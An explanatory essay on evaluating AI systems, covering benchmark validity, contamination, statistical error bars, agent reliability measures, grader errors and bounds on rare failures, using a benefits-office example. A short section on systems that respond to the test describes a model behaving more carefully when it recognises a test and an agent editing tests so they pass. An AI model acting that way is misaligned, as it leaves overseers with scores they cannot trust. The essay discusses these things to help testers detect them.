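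The BBQ benchmark appears to be mislabeled. It is supposed to measure social bias, but accuracy on it correlates more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. This matters because AI companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a model.

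The weak agreement among safety benchmarks is harder to interpret. Desai and colleagues caution that a concept such as bias may have several separate parts, so two good tests of it could disagree. They also did not control for general ability, which may raise a model's scores on everything and make different concepts look alike.

### Whether prediction is enough

A practical tester might care more about what a score predicts than what it means. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) argues that prediction is a core aspect of evaluation. Universities, for example, use standardised tests because they expect the results to predict success in a degree. The paper still calls construct validity crucial, but someone could go further and argue that testers don't need to settle what "reasoning" is if a benchmark identifies the models that will do well in use.

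Research on image recognition gives this view some support. Researchers who rebuilt ImageNet with new photographs found that models did 11% to 14% worse on them but kept the same ranking. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet rankings carry over to other image tasks much better than scores do, and that this is enough to track progress. However, *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) notes that rankings are stable only when all the models learned from the same data, and competing language models usually did not.

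A ranking would not be enough for the health service anyway, because the best of five chatbots may still be worse than a search engine. The health service needs to predict how people will do with the chatbot, but a new use has no past outcomes to base a prediction on. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) argues that the prediction can be based on constructs instead. If a system is excellent at clinical reasoning, communication and problem-solving, a tester could confidently predict that it will be a good medical assistant, even in kinds of practice that do not exist yet.

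In the trial with 1,298 people, the models had the medical knowledge but their users still did badly, so assuming that a knowledgeable model will help its users looks too confident. Thinking about the construct, the ability a test is meant to measure, does show that the exam left out getting the relevant facts from a worried person with no medical training. Testers can measure that skill next, whereas a weak correlation between MedQA scores and users' choices would not identify it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) tries to both explain and predict performance by rating how much of each general ability a test question demands.

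Evidence about structure can also conflict with evidence about prediction, as it did in Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026). Zhu studied a public leaderboard of twelve benchmarks and asked whether the four that imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use measure anything distinct. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of scores that rise and fall together, found a single general factor across 96 model configurations and no separate one for the four. Zhu then predicted each benchmark's scores from the other eleven. For the four work benchmarks, a plain average of the others explained 77% of the variation, while a three-factor summary explained 81%.

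The average therefore missed a little information, and the advantage reversed when Zhu used a different family of prediction methods. Zhu recommends that anyone who claims a benchmark is valid say which kind of test it passed. Both tests compare benchmarks only with other benchmarks, so neither can show how well a model would do in a real job.

### Leaked questions, wrong answers and shortcuts

A valid test can stop being valid if its questions end up in a model's training data. This is called contamination, and a contaminated model may be repeating a memorised answer when it appears to work one out. Bean, Kearns and colleagues consider contamination likely even when developers act in good faith. They also describe a slower version of the problem, in which researchers keep whatever techniques raise the score on a popular benchmark, until their methods suit that benchmark better than the ability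 it is meant to measure.

Benchmark designers can keep some questions secret, or put a unique string of characters in the published files so that developers can find those files and leave them out of training. A tester can also write new questions of the same kind and see whether models score lower on them. Models did significantly worse on new questions resembling GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Bean, Kearns and colleagues think the likely reason is contamination, meaning that GSM8K questions were in the training data.

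A lower score on new questions does not prove contamination, though. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet with new photographs, scores dropped less for newer and more accurate models. If years of tuning to the old photographs had caused the drop, it should not have shrunk over time, so the researchers attributed it to small differences in how they had collected the new ones. Testers who write new questions should therefore check that the questions are no harder than the old ones, perhaps by giving both sets to people.

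Wrong answer keys cause the opposite problem, because a system loses marks for correct answers. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 40 of them. A system answers 980 correctly, and the key is right on the 20 it misses. It scores 94%, and two-thirds of its 60 apparent mistakes are errors in the key. This share grows as systems improve. A model that had memorised the faulty key could outscore one that answered every question correctly.

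Some questions also have more than one good answer. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet photographs could reasonably have several labels, although the benchmark allowed only one. The simplest way to find such problems is to reread the questions that strong systems get "wrong". Outsiders can do this only if the tester publishes the result for each question, which *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes as standard practice. A language model used to mark answers in place of a fixed key makes errors of its own, which the next section covers.

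A system can also get the right answer for the wrong reason. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes image classifiers that recognised cows much more readily on grass than on a beach, because they had learned to use the background as a shortcut. A test of ordinary farm photographs would not have shown this. Wallach and colleagues mention a similar problem in arithmetic, where models' results were related to how often particular numbers appeared in their training data.

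To look for a shortcut, a tester changes something that should not matter and keeps everything else the same. For example, the tester might show the cow on a beach or use rarer numbers in the sum. The health service's test could give the same symptoms to a patient with a different name or job.

### The set-up, and systems that respond to the test

Scores also depend on the instructions, tools and software around a model. The model in the GSM8K paper, for example, had a calculator. Bean, Kearns and colleagues suggest letting models answer with an expression for the scoring software to calculate, so that scores do not depend on whether a tester supplied a calculator. Suppose a model scores 100% on a benchmark in a set-up adapted to it, and 70% in the standard set-up. Both scores would be genuine, but the standard set-up is better for comparing models because each one works under the same conditions.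 The adapted set-up is better evidence of what a customer could achieve by building similar software around the model, but a customer without such software should not expect 100%.

Small differences in the instructions can also affect test results. Desai and colleagues, who gave models no worked examples, compared some of their rankings with those from HELM, an older project that showed models a few examples before each question. On ten shared benchmarks, the average rank correlation was 0.74, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. On four benchmarks that required a short written answer to match the key exactly, it was 0.25, probably because models without examples gave their answers in the wrong form. Only three models appeared in both projects, so these figures are rough. A tester can check for this problem by measuring separately whether a model can follow the answer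 format, and by letting it try again when only the format is wrong.

A more capable system may recognise that it is being tested. Invented names, unusually tidy instructions or a database with only six customers could reveal this. If the system then behaves more carefully than it would in ordinary use, the score measures only its behaviour when it recognises a test. Repeating the test would not fix this, because every run would contain the same clues.

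An agent may also score well without doing the task. An agent asked to repair a program until its tests pass might edit the tests instead. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that a review for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre listed gaming among nine systemic problems with AI benchmarks.

To guard against this, testers can keep the answers and the scoring code where the agent cannot reach them. They should also read the record of what the agent did, especially when it scores well, because the final score can be the same whether the agent did the work or avoided it. Checking for test awareness is harder because it means comparing the system's behaviour in the test with its behaviour in ordinary use, which does not exist before launch.

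### Testing with the people who will use it

Field evaluation studies a system while people use it, at work or in a similar setting. Schwartz and Waters describe a workplace study that shows why this is useful. Researchers who observed staff using generative AI found that they were handling several AI-assisted tasks at once, had taken on broader jobs and were doing more intense and fragmented work. Managers who had seen only capability scores might have expected the technology to save time.

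Studies like this usually cover one workplace, so their results are hard to compare. In March 2026 Schwartz and Waters proposed a shared facility, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University. It would have general panels of thousands of paid or volunteer participants for some questions, and specialised panels of people such as nurses or civil servants for others. Panel members would work through realistic scenarios with commercial AI systems and report what they did. The software would log whether they used the system or ignored it, how many steps they took, when they overrode its advice and when they went back to their old way of working.

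FRAME would also run the same scenarios through a scripted chatbot session with no human user, and score both versions with the same rubric. The difference between the scores is an estimate of the gap between performance in tests and in use. A transport company could use this comparison to see which steps in rerouting a delivery the AI can handle alone and which still need a dispatcher. The sponsors would first have to say what they want to know. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026), a companion paper, is about turning an organisation's concerns into defined constructs, and warns against treating labels such as "helpfulness" as self-explanatory.

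FRAME would recreate workplaces instead of observing real ones, which protects private data but leaves out some of the pressures of an actual job. It would study serious harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, only through milder substitute scenarios, for ethical reasons. The March proposal did not yet give exact formulas for its measures.

It also includes simulated users based on the recorded behaviour of real ones, which would make later tests cheaper. But when Bean, Payne and colleagues replaced the participants in their medical trial with language models playing patients, the simulated patients got better results than real people, with less variation, and the two sets of results correlated only weakly. Simulations based on real records may match people more closely, but FRAME would have to check them against new groups of people.

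These checks take much more work than running a benchmark. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours of computing on high-end chips for their whole study of 53 models. The medical trial needed 1,298 people to test three models on ten scenarios, and by the time its results appeared in February 2026, developers had released newer models.

FRAME proposes to recruit and run the panels centrally, so that each organisation does not have to build its own. Sponsors would pay to test a system, assemble a specialised panel or license detailed results, although the proposal gives no prices. They could choose the questions, but the university's policies would govern the methods and what gets published. This would protect the answers from the sponsors' influence, but questions that no sponsor wants to pay for may go unstudied.

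A benefits office with little money could still ask a few dozen claimants to use its assistant while a caseworker watches. That would be too few people to measure the success rate precisely, but the office would soon see whether claimants leave out facts the assistant needs and whether they understand its answers.

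## Measuring how consistent the results are

The benefits office now has 200 test questions that represent its claimants' problems well. It asks a new assistant each question once and gets 160 correct answers, a score of 80%. The score might change if the office ran the test again, because some answers vary from run to run. It might also change if the office drew a different 200 questions from the same records.

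The standard error measures how far an estimated score typically falls from the true value because of limited sampling. A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above. If the office repeated the whole exercise many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

### Variation between tasks and between runs

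Some questions are harder than others, and the between-task variance measures how much their success rates differ. The within-task variance measures how much the result changes when the assistant answers the same question again. For a question that the assistant gets right with probability p, it is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 0.5 and zero when the answer is always right or always wrong. The tester averages this over all the questions. With n tasks and K runs of each:

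Variance of the mean score = (between-task variance + within-task variance / K) / n

The standard error is the square root of this variance. Suppose the assistant always gets 136 of the 200 questions right, gets each of another 48 right half the time and never gets the other 16 right. Its average is 80%, the between-task variance is 0.10 and the within-task variance is 0.06. With one run per question, the standard error is √(0.16 / 200), or 0.028. With five runs per question, it is √(0.112 / 200), or 0.024.

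Five times as much testing makes little difference here because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. But if the office only wants to know how the assistant does on these 200 questions, that choice adds no uncertainty, so the formula no longer includes the between-task variance.

| Runs per question | Standard error for all similar questions | Standard error for these 200 questions |
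|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.028 | 0.017 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| Unlimited | 0.022 | 0 |

The office has to estimate both variances from its results. If c of the K runs on a question are correct, the question's estimated success rate is p̂ = c / K and its estimated within-task variance is p̂(1 − p̂) × K / (K − 1). To estimate the between-task variance, the office averages the within-task variances across questions, divides by K and subtracts the result from the variance of the estimated success rates. This requires at least two runs per question, because the office can't tell from a single run whether a question is hard or the assistant was unlucky.

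### Two questions a score can answer

After five runs of each question, the 95% interval is 78.5% to 81.5% for these 200 questions and 75.4% to 84.6% for all questions like them. An engineer checking whether last night's update changed the results on a fixed test needs the narrower interval. The office needs the wider one because it wants to know how often claimants will get correct answers. In *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, Binette and Reiter (2024) recommend deciding before the test exactly what to estimate, a practice they adapt from guidelines for clinical trials.

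The choice also affects how to divide a fixed number of test runs. A thousand runs could cover 200 questions five times each or 1,000 different questions once. For predicting performance on similar questions, the standard error is 0.024 in the first case and 0.013 in the second. A tester who repeats 200 questions but treats the results as 1,000 independent answers will also report 0.013, which is wrong for both purposes.

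New questions cost money to write and check, so repeating old ones can still be worthwhile. The most economical number of runs per question is:

K = √((within-task variance / between-task variance) × (cost of a new question / cost of a run))

If a new question costs 20 times as much as a run, the best number of runs is √(0.6 × 20), or about 3.5. If a caseworker has to mark every answer, each run costs more, so the best number falls.

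### NIST's guidance and mixed models

NIST has two documents on these questions, at different stages. *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2), its January 2026 guidance on benchmarks, is still a draft. NIST took comments until 31 March, and in early December its list of news from its AI testing centre included no final version. NIST now calls the centre CAISSI instead of CAISI. The final version of AI 800-2 may appear under a different number, because NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a draft with a new style of number, SP 2400-801.

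The AI 800-2 draft identifies the same two sources of variation as the formula above, the sampling of answers and of test items. It presents the number of runs per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers at Princeton University argued in their comment on the draft that repeated runs should be a basic requirement, because the pattern of results on each task shows whether failures are systematic or random.

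*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's summary, *New Report*, warns that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It adds that the usual standard error, the standard deviation of the results divided by √n, is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. In NIST's single-run test, this method gives a standard error of 0.028 for benchmark accuracy, but the correct value is 0.017.

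The report proposes generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI testing. A simple one for a single assistant looks like this:

log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = a + bᵢ

Here pᵢ is the chance of a correct answer to question i, a is the assistant's general ability, and bᵢ is how much easier or harder the question is than average. The analyst treats the values of bᵢ as random draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width from the results. Military testers use the same idea when a system performs differently from day to day. Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* explains that the method lets them account for those differences and still draw conclusions about days when they did no testing.

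NIST tried the method on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks. Its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from a plain average, often with narrower confidence intervals. It also estimated each question's difficulty. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the chemistry questions were particularly difficult for the models. The question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models.

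The method can also separate the two variances for different kinds of task. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. Each table question tended to get the same result from run to run, but some were much harder than others. For the logic questions, results varied more between runs of the same question and less between questions. Extra runs would therefore help more with the logic questions than with the table questions, where adding questions would help more.

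The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. The benefits office's 200 questions would fit this simple model badly, because the assistant always gets 136 of them right and the model can't represent a probability of exactly 1. NIST notes that analysts can check some of the assumptions and may find faults in the benchmark by doing so. An office without a statistician could use the simpler formula and test the assistant on more questions.

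### Comparisons, groups of tasks and small samples

Suppose a rival assistant gets 87% on the same 200 questions, with one run each. If the office treats the scores as two unrelated samples, the standard error of the 7-point difference is 3.7 points. The interval runs from −0.2 to 14.2 points, so the office can't rule out that the two are equally good.

Comparing the answers question by question gives a clearer result. The rival was right on 23 questions that the first assistant got wrong, and wrong on 9 that the first got right. The other 168 had the same result for both. If each question is scored +1, −1 or 0, the mean score has a standard error of 0.028, so the interval for the difference is 1.5 to 12.5 points and the rival is probably better. Pairing helps because both assistants answered the same questions, so a selection that happened to be easy would have raised both scores.

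Related questions increase the standard error. If the 200 questions come from 40 claimants' files, five from each, an assistant that misunderstands one claimant's situation may get several of that claimant's questions wrong. With m questions in each group and a correlation of ρ between results in the same group, the variance of the score grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If ρ is 0.3, the factor is 2.2 and the single-run standard error rises from 0.028 to 0.042. The 200 questions then give the office about as much information as 91 unrelated questions would.

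A tester can rearrange these formulas to calculate how many questions a test needs. The office would need about 680 unrelated questions, each run once, to estimate the assistant's accuracy to within 3 points with 95% confidence. It would need nearly 1,400 to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 3-point difference between two assistants that disagree on 16% of questions. A difference of one or two points between models on a 200-question benchmark is therefore weak evidence that either is better.

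These are standard statistical methods. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a manuscript from the AI company Anthropic, brought them to the attention of people who test language models. Its equations are for large samples. *Analyzing LLM Evaluations*, a talk that starts from the manuscript's approach, calls it correct but "very myopic", because more flexible statistical models have existed for about half a century and handle far more kinds of data.

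The large-sample equations can fail badly on a small test. If an assistant gets 19 of 20 questions right, the usual equation gives an interval from 85% to 105%, even though a score can't exceed 100%. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, gives 76% to 99%. If the assistant gets all 20 right, the usual equation gives a standard error of zero, as if the test had proved the assistant perfect. The next section deals with tests that find no failures.

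The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, developed HiBayES, a set of statistical models for small tests and grouped data. HiBayES can work with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. It accounts separately for repeated runs of the same question, questions within the same subject, and different models answering the same questions. The institute warns that analysts who ignore this grouping may overestimate or underestimate what a model can do.

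### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An average can also hide how success is spread across tasks. Testers use two measures that look at several runs of the same task together. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If the runs are independent and a task's success rate is p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

For each task, the tester calculates pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. The tester then averages each measure across tasks. Suppose one agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task. Its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 0.43. Another agent always succeeds on half its tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest. It also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is (1 + 0.8⁸) / 2, or 0.58. Both agents have a pass@8 of almost exactly 1, so pass@8 would not distinguish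 them.

Pass@k suits work where there is a way to pick out a good result. A programmer who asks for eight versions of a function and has a thorough set of automatic tests needs only one version to work. A claimant at the benefits office has no such tests and doesn't know to ask again after getting a wrong answer. Pass^k is more relevant when many people bring the same problem or one person relies on the system for the same task every day.

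Raising the observed success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average. If c of K runs succeeded, an unbiased estimate is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all K. For seven successes in eight runs, this gives a pass^4 of 35 / 70, or 0.50, while (7/8)⁴ is 0.59. The office needs at least k runs of each task, and should spread them over time if it wants the result to reflect changes in server load or updates by the provider.

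### Agent reliability and capability

A high pass^k shows that an agent keeps getting the right result, but not whether it takes the same steps, costs about the same each time or can predict when it is likely to fail. Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve measures that also cover these properties.

| Dimension | What the tester measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same outcome, use a similar mix of actions, take them in a similar order and cost about the same |
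| Robustness | How much accuracy remains when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How many tasks the agent completes without breaking a rule, and how serious the violations are |

To measure outcome consistency, the tester runs each task several times, finds the success rate p̂ and averages (2p̂ − 1)² over the tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0, so an agent that fails every run of every task gets a perfect score. The measure also overstates consistency when each task is run only a few times. With five runs, a task with a true success rate of 50% scores 0.2 on average instead of 0, because chance moves the observed success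 rate away from 50%, which raises the score.

The predictability measures also need to be read together. An agent that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users choose which answers to check. For that, the agent has to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, a property called discrimination.

Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall reliability score by averaging consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave safety out because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

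The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Agents using these models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of web research and file handling, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, running each task five times. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA.

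Outcome consistency stayed low even in recent models. Agents usually chose similar kinds of action from run to run but took them in different orders, and the amount of computing they used varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

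It is plausible that reliability lags behind accuracy, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The researchers used two benchmarks, each with one set of supporting software. The τ-bench set has only 26 tasks because an earlier study had found errors in 24 of the original 50. With 26 tasks and the variances from the benefits example, the standard error of an accuracy score would be more than 6 points even after five runs per task. Removing the 24 faulty tasks improved predictability scores for almost every agent, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

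Where a model allowed it, the researchers also set the temperature to zero so that sampling would not add to the variation. Customers who use a higher temperature may see less consistency than the study found. High accuracy also limits how inconsistent an agent can be. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.81, whereas one that succeeds half the time could score anything from 0 to 1. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the results for each agent, so buyers can check the measures that matter for a particular job instead of relying on the overall average.

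Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, propose a stricter standard for success. They count a correct answer as a failure if the system's recorded reasoning was unsound, and a referral to a person as a success if the system detects that it lacks support for a conclusion. The referral rule would suit the benefits office, where "I need to pass this to a caseworker" is often the right answer. The reasoning rule is harder to apply, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached the answer.

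### Release tests that tolerate variation

Developers of ordinary software run automatic tests before each release and expect every one to pass. They call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when the software hasn't changed. Flaky tests are normally a nuisance to fix, but Huo and colleagues point out that a language-model agent can make any test flaky. A system that passes each of 200 tests 99% of the time will pass all 200 in a single run only 13% of the time.

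The benefits assistant has the same problem. If the office runs its 200 questions twice without changing anything, about 12 answers that were right the first time will be wrong the second time, and about 12 that were wrong will be right. A developer who changed the instructions between runs might spend a day investigating 12 new failures that the change did not cause.

Part of the solution is to write tests that accept any correct answer, however the assistant words it. For example, a tester can ask about the same claim with higher savings and check that the assistant does not quote a larger payment. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing because it checks how the answer changes when the question changes. It can find errors even when nobody has worked out the right payment.

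The other part is to run each test several times and set a threshold. Suppose the assistant should ask about savings before it says whether someone qualifies. The office would accept a version that does this 95% of the time and wants to block one that does it only 80%. The office can calculate in advance how often different numbers of runs and thresholds would lead to the wrong decision.

| Rule for release | Chance of blocking the 95% version | Chance of releasing the 80% version |
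|---|---|---|
| 20 successes in 20 runs | 64% | 1% |
| At least 18 in 20 | 8% | 21% |
| At least 45 in 50 | 4% | 5% |

The office has to fix the number of runs beforehand. If developers can repeat the 18-in-20 test after a failure, the bad version has about an even chance of passing within three attempts. Rerunning a flaky test until it passes is common with ordinary software, but for an AI system it amounts to measuring pass@k (whether at least one of k attempts succeeds) when users need something closer to pass^k (whether all k succeed).

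The office can compare the new version with the old one on a whole set of questions. A rule that releases the new version unless it is significantly worse makes a small test easier to pass than a large one. With one run of each question on both versions, the interval around the difference is nearly 5 points either way, so a version that scored 4 points lower would pass. It is safer to require evidence that the new version is no more than, say, 3 points worse. If both versions have the variances in the example, five runs per question narrow the interval to about 2 points either way. A version that scored half a point lower would then pass, because the bottom of the interval, −2.6 points, is within the 3-point limit.

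Some failures, such as showing one claimant's records to another, should block a release however well the system performs on average. Rabanser and colleagues suggest requiring minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to full use, with stricter levels when no person reviews its work. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be useful to a caseworker who checks everything, but unacceptable if it sends decisions directly to claimants.

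Companies can build such rules into their release software. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of ways to control AI systems in use and describes pipelines that automatically block an update that misses a safety threshold. Relatively few of the studies tested their methods under realistic working conditions. Huo and colleagues also report that no accepted standard exists for how much testing an agent needs, so each project sets its own thresholds. Pan and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts whenever anyone changes the model, its instructions or its tools, since the old results may no longer apply.

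### Measuring errors in the marking

All these calculations assume that the marks are right. Someone has to judge free-text answers, and testers increasingly use another language model to do it. *Best Practice* (NAAIMES, 2026) advises checking automatic marking against human judgements on a representative sample of answers, and using the same grader and marking rules for every system in a comparison.

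The percentage of marks on which two graders agree can be misleading when most answers are correct. Suppose a caseworker and a model grader each mark the same 100 answers.

| | Model grader: correct | Model grader: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker: correct | 84 | 6 |
| Caseworker: wrong | 6 | 4 |

They agree on 88 answers, which sounds good. But each marked 90 answers correct, so they would have agreed on about 82 by chance. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

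κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or only 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement. The table shows that the model grader found only four of the ten answers that the caseworker marked wrong. Both graders gave the assistant 90%, so comparing only their totals would have hidden their disagreement.

If the errors go mostly in one direction, they bias the score. Suppose a grader accepts 98% of correct answers but also accepts 40% of wrong ones. An assistant with a true accuracy of 80% will score 0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.40, or 86.4%. Running the test more often will not bring this figure closer to 80%. A tester who knows both error rates can correct it:

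True accuracy = (measured accuracy − share of wrong answers accepted) / (share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)

In this case, (0.864 − 0.40) / (0.98 − 0.40) gives 80% again. The same grader would make improvements look smaller than they are. If the assistant's true accuracy rose from 80% to 90%, its measured score would rise by only 5.8 points.

The correction needs good estimates of the grader's error rates. If caseworkers check 100 random answers from an assistant that is right 80% of the time, they will see only about 20 wrong ones. An estimate that the grader accepts 40% of wrong answers will then have a standard error of 11 percentage points. The office could add deliberately wrong answers to the sample, provided they resemble the assistant's real mistakes.

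The correction also assumes that the grader makes the same kinds of error for every system. A grader that favours long answers would give an unfair advantage to an assistant that writes them. The office can check for this by lengthening some answers without changing their content and seeing whether the marks go up. If the grader compares two answers side by side, the tester can swap their order and see whether it still picks the same answer. Running the grader several times on the same answer shows how much its marks vary at random, but can't reveal a bias that appears in every run.

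Human judgements also need checking for consistency. Nirujan and colleagues report that two of them used the same written criteria to decide which studies to include in their review. Their kappa was 0.43 when they judged titles and abstracts, and 0.28 when they read 455 studies in full. They settled the conflicts by discussion. The low figures may partly reflect how few studies qualified, since kappa can be low when one answer is rare, even if the reviewers agree on most cases. This is a good reason to publish the full table of agreements and disagreements alongside kappa.

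The benefits office could have two caseworkers mark the same sample separately, without knowing which assistant wrote each answer. If they often disagree, the office should look at those answers before blaming the model grader, because the marking rules may be unclear or the benefit rules may allow more than one answer. Princeton's researchers had a language model check agents' full records for broken rules and quote the evidence for each violation. A caseworker can use the quotation to check a disputed mark without reading the whole conversation, but caseworkers still need to read some of the conversations in which the grader found nothing wrong.

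## Estimating how often rare failures occur

Suppose the benefits assistant shows one claimant's records to another once in every 5,000 conversations. At 10,000 conversations a day, it would leak records twice daily. These leaks lower its average score by only 0.02 percentage points, and a test of 200 questions has only a 4% chance of revealing a leak. The office therefore needs a separate estimate for each kind of serious failure.

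### What a clean test can show

Say the office runs n tests and sees no leak. If every run has the same chance p of a leak, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

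p ≈ 3 / n

This is the 95% upper bound, the upper limit of a one-sided confidence interval. If the true rate were any higher, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 in 67 | about 14,900 |
| 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| about 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
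| about 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

For a service used a million times a day, three million test runs without a failure equal three days of use, and they do not rule out about one failure a day.

One failure during the test raises the requirement. The tester now has to include the chance of seeing exactly one failure:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

If one failure occurs in n runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is p ≈ 4.74 / n. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 4,740 runs with one failure, or about 6,300 with two. An office that stops at 2,995 runs with one failure can claim only a rate below about 1 in 630.

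As with release tests, the office has to set the number of runs beforehand. If it plans 2,995 runs but extends the test to 4,740 whenever it sees one failure, a system that fails once in 1,000 uses will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

If the grader overlooks 40% of leaks, finding none in n runs gives an upper bound of 5 / n instead of 3 / n, and the number of runs needed rises from 2,995 to about 5,000. False alarms do less damage than missed leaks because a caseworker can check each one.

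### How the assumptions fail for language models

The bound assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the office's 3,000 runs are 100 scenarios repeated 30 times each. If a leak depends mostly on the scenario, the office has evidence closer to that from 100 independent runs than from 3,000, and the bound is closer to 3% than 0.1%.

Failures can also come in clusters. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes programs whose internal state goes wrong at the first failure, which makes the next one more likely. Something similar can happen in a long conversation, because a chatbot computes each reply from text that includes its earlier mistakes. Tests that always start a new conversation would miss these clusters.

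Independence also matters when one model checks another. Pan and colleagues point to evidence that agents built on the same model often fail together. If the assistant leaks once in 1,000 conversations and the checker misses one leak in 1,000, multiplying the two rates gives one undetected leak in a million conversations, but this assumes that the two fail independently. If the same odd request confuses both, the true rate could be close to 1 in 1,000.

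The test inputs also have to match the operational profile, which describes the inputs and conditions a system will meet in use and how often each occurs. This is hard for language models because small changes in wording can have large effects. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword 309 harmful requests, 25 times each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobia, rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Microsoft's Phi-4 model from about one in a million to 19%. A failure rate therefore applies to a model used by a particular population, and it can change if that population changes.

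Finally, the system has to stay the same throughout the test. At one run per second, three million runs take 35 days, and the provider of a hosted model may change it in that time. Fixing a failure also changes the system. An office that corrects a leak found on run 2,000 can't simply continue the count from run 2,001, because the correction may have caused a new problem elsewhere.

### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

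Engineers had to estimate how often rare failures occur long before chatbots existed. A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue that this requirement is reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

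In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, the program would run for ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait about 114 years for one failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

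Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what a clean record says about the future. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the tester knows nothing else about it, they calculate:

Chance of t more hours without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has an even chance of surviving another thousand, and it would need a billion failure-free hours of testing to have an even chance of surviving a billion more.

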